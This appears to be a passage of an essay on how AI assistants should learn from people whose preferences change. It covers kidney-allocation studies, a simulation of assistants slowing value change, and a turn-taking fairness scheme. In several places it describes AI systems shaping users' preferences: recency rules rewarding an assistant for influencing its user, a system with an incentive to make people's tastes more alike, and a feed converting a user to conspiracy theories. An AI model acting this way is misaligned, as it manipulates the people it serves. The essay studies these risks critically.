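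Favouring recent answers has two other weaknesses. An assistant has had the most time to shape its user's latest answers, so this rule can reward it for influencing the user, though nobody was pushing the participants in the kidney experiment either way. A system may also fail to detect a change because of what it selects to show. *PREFER* (2026), a test of a system that tailors summaries of reviews, simulated a user whose interest moved from one aspect of the reviews to another. Two versions of the system followed the change with a delay, but the one that selected its evidence partly at random caught up better, apparently because it was less likely to keep showing what the user used to care about.

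Treating variation as noise can look like pooling, but it leads to a much more confident conclusion. Assume that the person really prefers one patient, that neither is more likely beforehand, and that each answer has an independent 20% chance of being a slip. Eleven answers for A and nine for B then make the odds that the person prefers A

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{11-9} = 16 \text{ to } 1,$$

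or about 94%. But if the person does prefer A, nine of the 20 answers were slips, and at a 20% slip rate there is only about a 1% chance of that many. The designer should then doubt the assumption before trusting the 94%.

Concluding that the person has changed would be just as hasty. If the same 20 answers had come in random order, the two halves would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. Among thousands of users, many apparent changes of mind would arise by chance.

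None of these three calculations gives 80%, which would be the right figure if the early answers were carefully thought through and the late ones came from fatigue. Finding out requires asking the person, so the system could show them both sets of answers when they are rested and ask which they stand by. They might endorse either set, or say that the two patients have equal claims.

Some of the same researchers interviewed 20 people about their choices between kidney patients for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). Four changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but when comparing two actual profiles, began to use working hours as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. In a record of choices, this would look like a new weight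 on working hours, but the explanation shows that the person cared about quality of life and had found a way to estimate it.

An interviewer's questions can also influence people, and people may invent a reason for a choice they made on impulse. Asking also takes time. Boerstler and colleagues think repeated questions are worthwhile for serious and difficult decisions such as allocating kidneys, but hardly necessary when someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. If the person is indifferent between two patients, the hospital still needs a fair way to choose, because the patients care who gets the kidney.

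### When a whole population changes

Combining people's answers can hide individual instability without removing it. For one hard pair of patients in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of responses favoured patient A, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. With 52 people, that much wavering can easily reverse such a narrow majority on a given day. A larger sample would average out random wavering, but not a change that affected everyone in the same direction.

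Tomašev and colleagues simulated what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant while society's norms were changing. Their model has 1,000 people and represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that work best in current conditions. This second point drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, as it might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis.

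At each step, people explore a little at random, move towards their neighbours' values and learn from the conditions around them. Their assistants also pull them towards a record of their past values. If $V$ is a person's current values and $M$ is the assistant's record, the record updates by

$$M_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)M + \lambda V,$$

where $\lambda$ is the assistant's learning rate. The researchers varied this rate, the strength of the assistant's pull, the influence of neighbours, how fast people learned from conditions and how those conditions changed. They call the pull "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term. It really measures how strongly an assistant influences its user.

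The main result is that a stronger pull leaves people further behind. For one person under steady drift, the delay in steps is

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w},$$

where $\alpha$ is the assistant's pull and $w$ is how fast the person learns from conditions. With the default $w = 0.05$, someone whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. With the default settings for the assistant, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the delay is 40 steps. Raising the pull to 0.5 makes it 120, and raising the learning rate to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40. An assistant with a strong influence therefore needs to update its picture of its user quickly.

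After a sudden, extreme change, people with a weak pull recovered quickly. Those with a strong pull stayed far from the new conditions and kept using their assistants. In the model, people trust an assistant that matches their own values, so neither detects that both sets of values are out of date.

The delay can also spread to institutions. If institutions adapt to people's values as fast as people learn from conditions, the default assistants slow the change in society's norms from one half to one third of the speed that outside events alone would produce.

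Developers' own standards, by contrast, can bring the values of two communities closer together even if the communities have no contact. Suppose conditions in one community suit a value of +1 and conditions in the other suit −1. With the default settings, if their assistants also move towards a neutral constitution as fast as towards their users, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them.

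Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence, and speeding up its learning, whenever a person's values don't suit current conditions. A real assistant can't observe which values would suit those conditions, so it would need some indirect signal.

The model also assumes that people should change their judgements as conditions change. The researchers admit that it doesn't distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift, and that an attachment to older values could protect people if respect for human rights were eroding. In the simulation, someone who held on to those rights would count as badly adapted. The simulation is good evidence that, under these assumptions, an assistant working from old data could slow changes in people's judgements, but a designer still has to decide when that would be bad.

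### Taking turns

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose that when members of a group disagree, even if none of them changes their mind, a system can satisfy different people at different times. In their scheme, a status function records how well each person has done so far, a filter picks when to check, and an aggregation function combines the results into one score.

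They give the example of an assistant that books restaurants for five friends and checks after every ten dinners how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food. It then multiplies all these counts. The calculation treats each friend at each check as a separate individual.

Suppose the assistant books 20 dinners for two friends, one who likes Thai food and one who likes Italian. If it alternates between the two cuisines, each friend has had five favourite dinners at the first check and ten at the second, so the score is $5 \times 5 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}500$. If it books ten Thai dinners and then ten Italian ones, the friend who likes Italian has had none at the first check, so the score is zero. A rule based only on the final totals would rate the two plans equally.

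The scheme could also share time between one person's selves, but it doesn't settle whose preferences the status function should use when tastes change. Suppose the assistant chooses only Thai food until the second friend comes to like it. Judged by current tastes, both friends are now easy to please. Klassen and colleagues warn that this may give a system an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. Taking fair turns therefore doesn't protect anyone whose preferences the system can change before their turn.

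### Bob and Diana

Suppose natural Bob refuses conspiracy theories all ten times a feed offers them. The feed then converts him, and he accepts the next ten offers. Pooling his answers gives 50% acceptance, and treating them as noisy can't separate the two options either. Favouring recent answers supports continuing to show him conspiracy theories. All three rules count the answers that the feed produced as ordinary evidence about Bob. Asking him again protects him only if the feed first stops showing him conspiracy theories for long enough that he recovers. To justify that pause, its designers need a reason to distrust his conversion, such as his lack of control over it.

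If Bob is already a believer when the feed starts recording his answers, every answer it records will favour more exposure. More data of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

Diana asks for nudges after a workout and refuses them on tired evenings. Her state predicts her answer almost perfectly, so it would be a mistake to treat the variation as noise. A trainer could see the pattern by recording how tired she was each time. A trainer who favoured recent answers would plan a nudge after each workout and cancel it whenever she objected.

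If the trainer asks Diana to reflect, her answer depends on whether she is energised after a workout or tired on the couch. The trainer could ask her in both states, then show her in each what she said in the other. If she agrees in both states that she wants one reminder and no argument, it can follow that. If her answers still differ, asking more often won't help.
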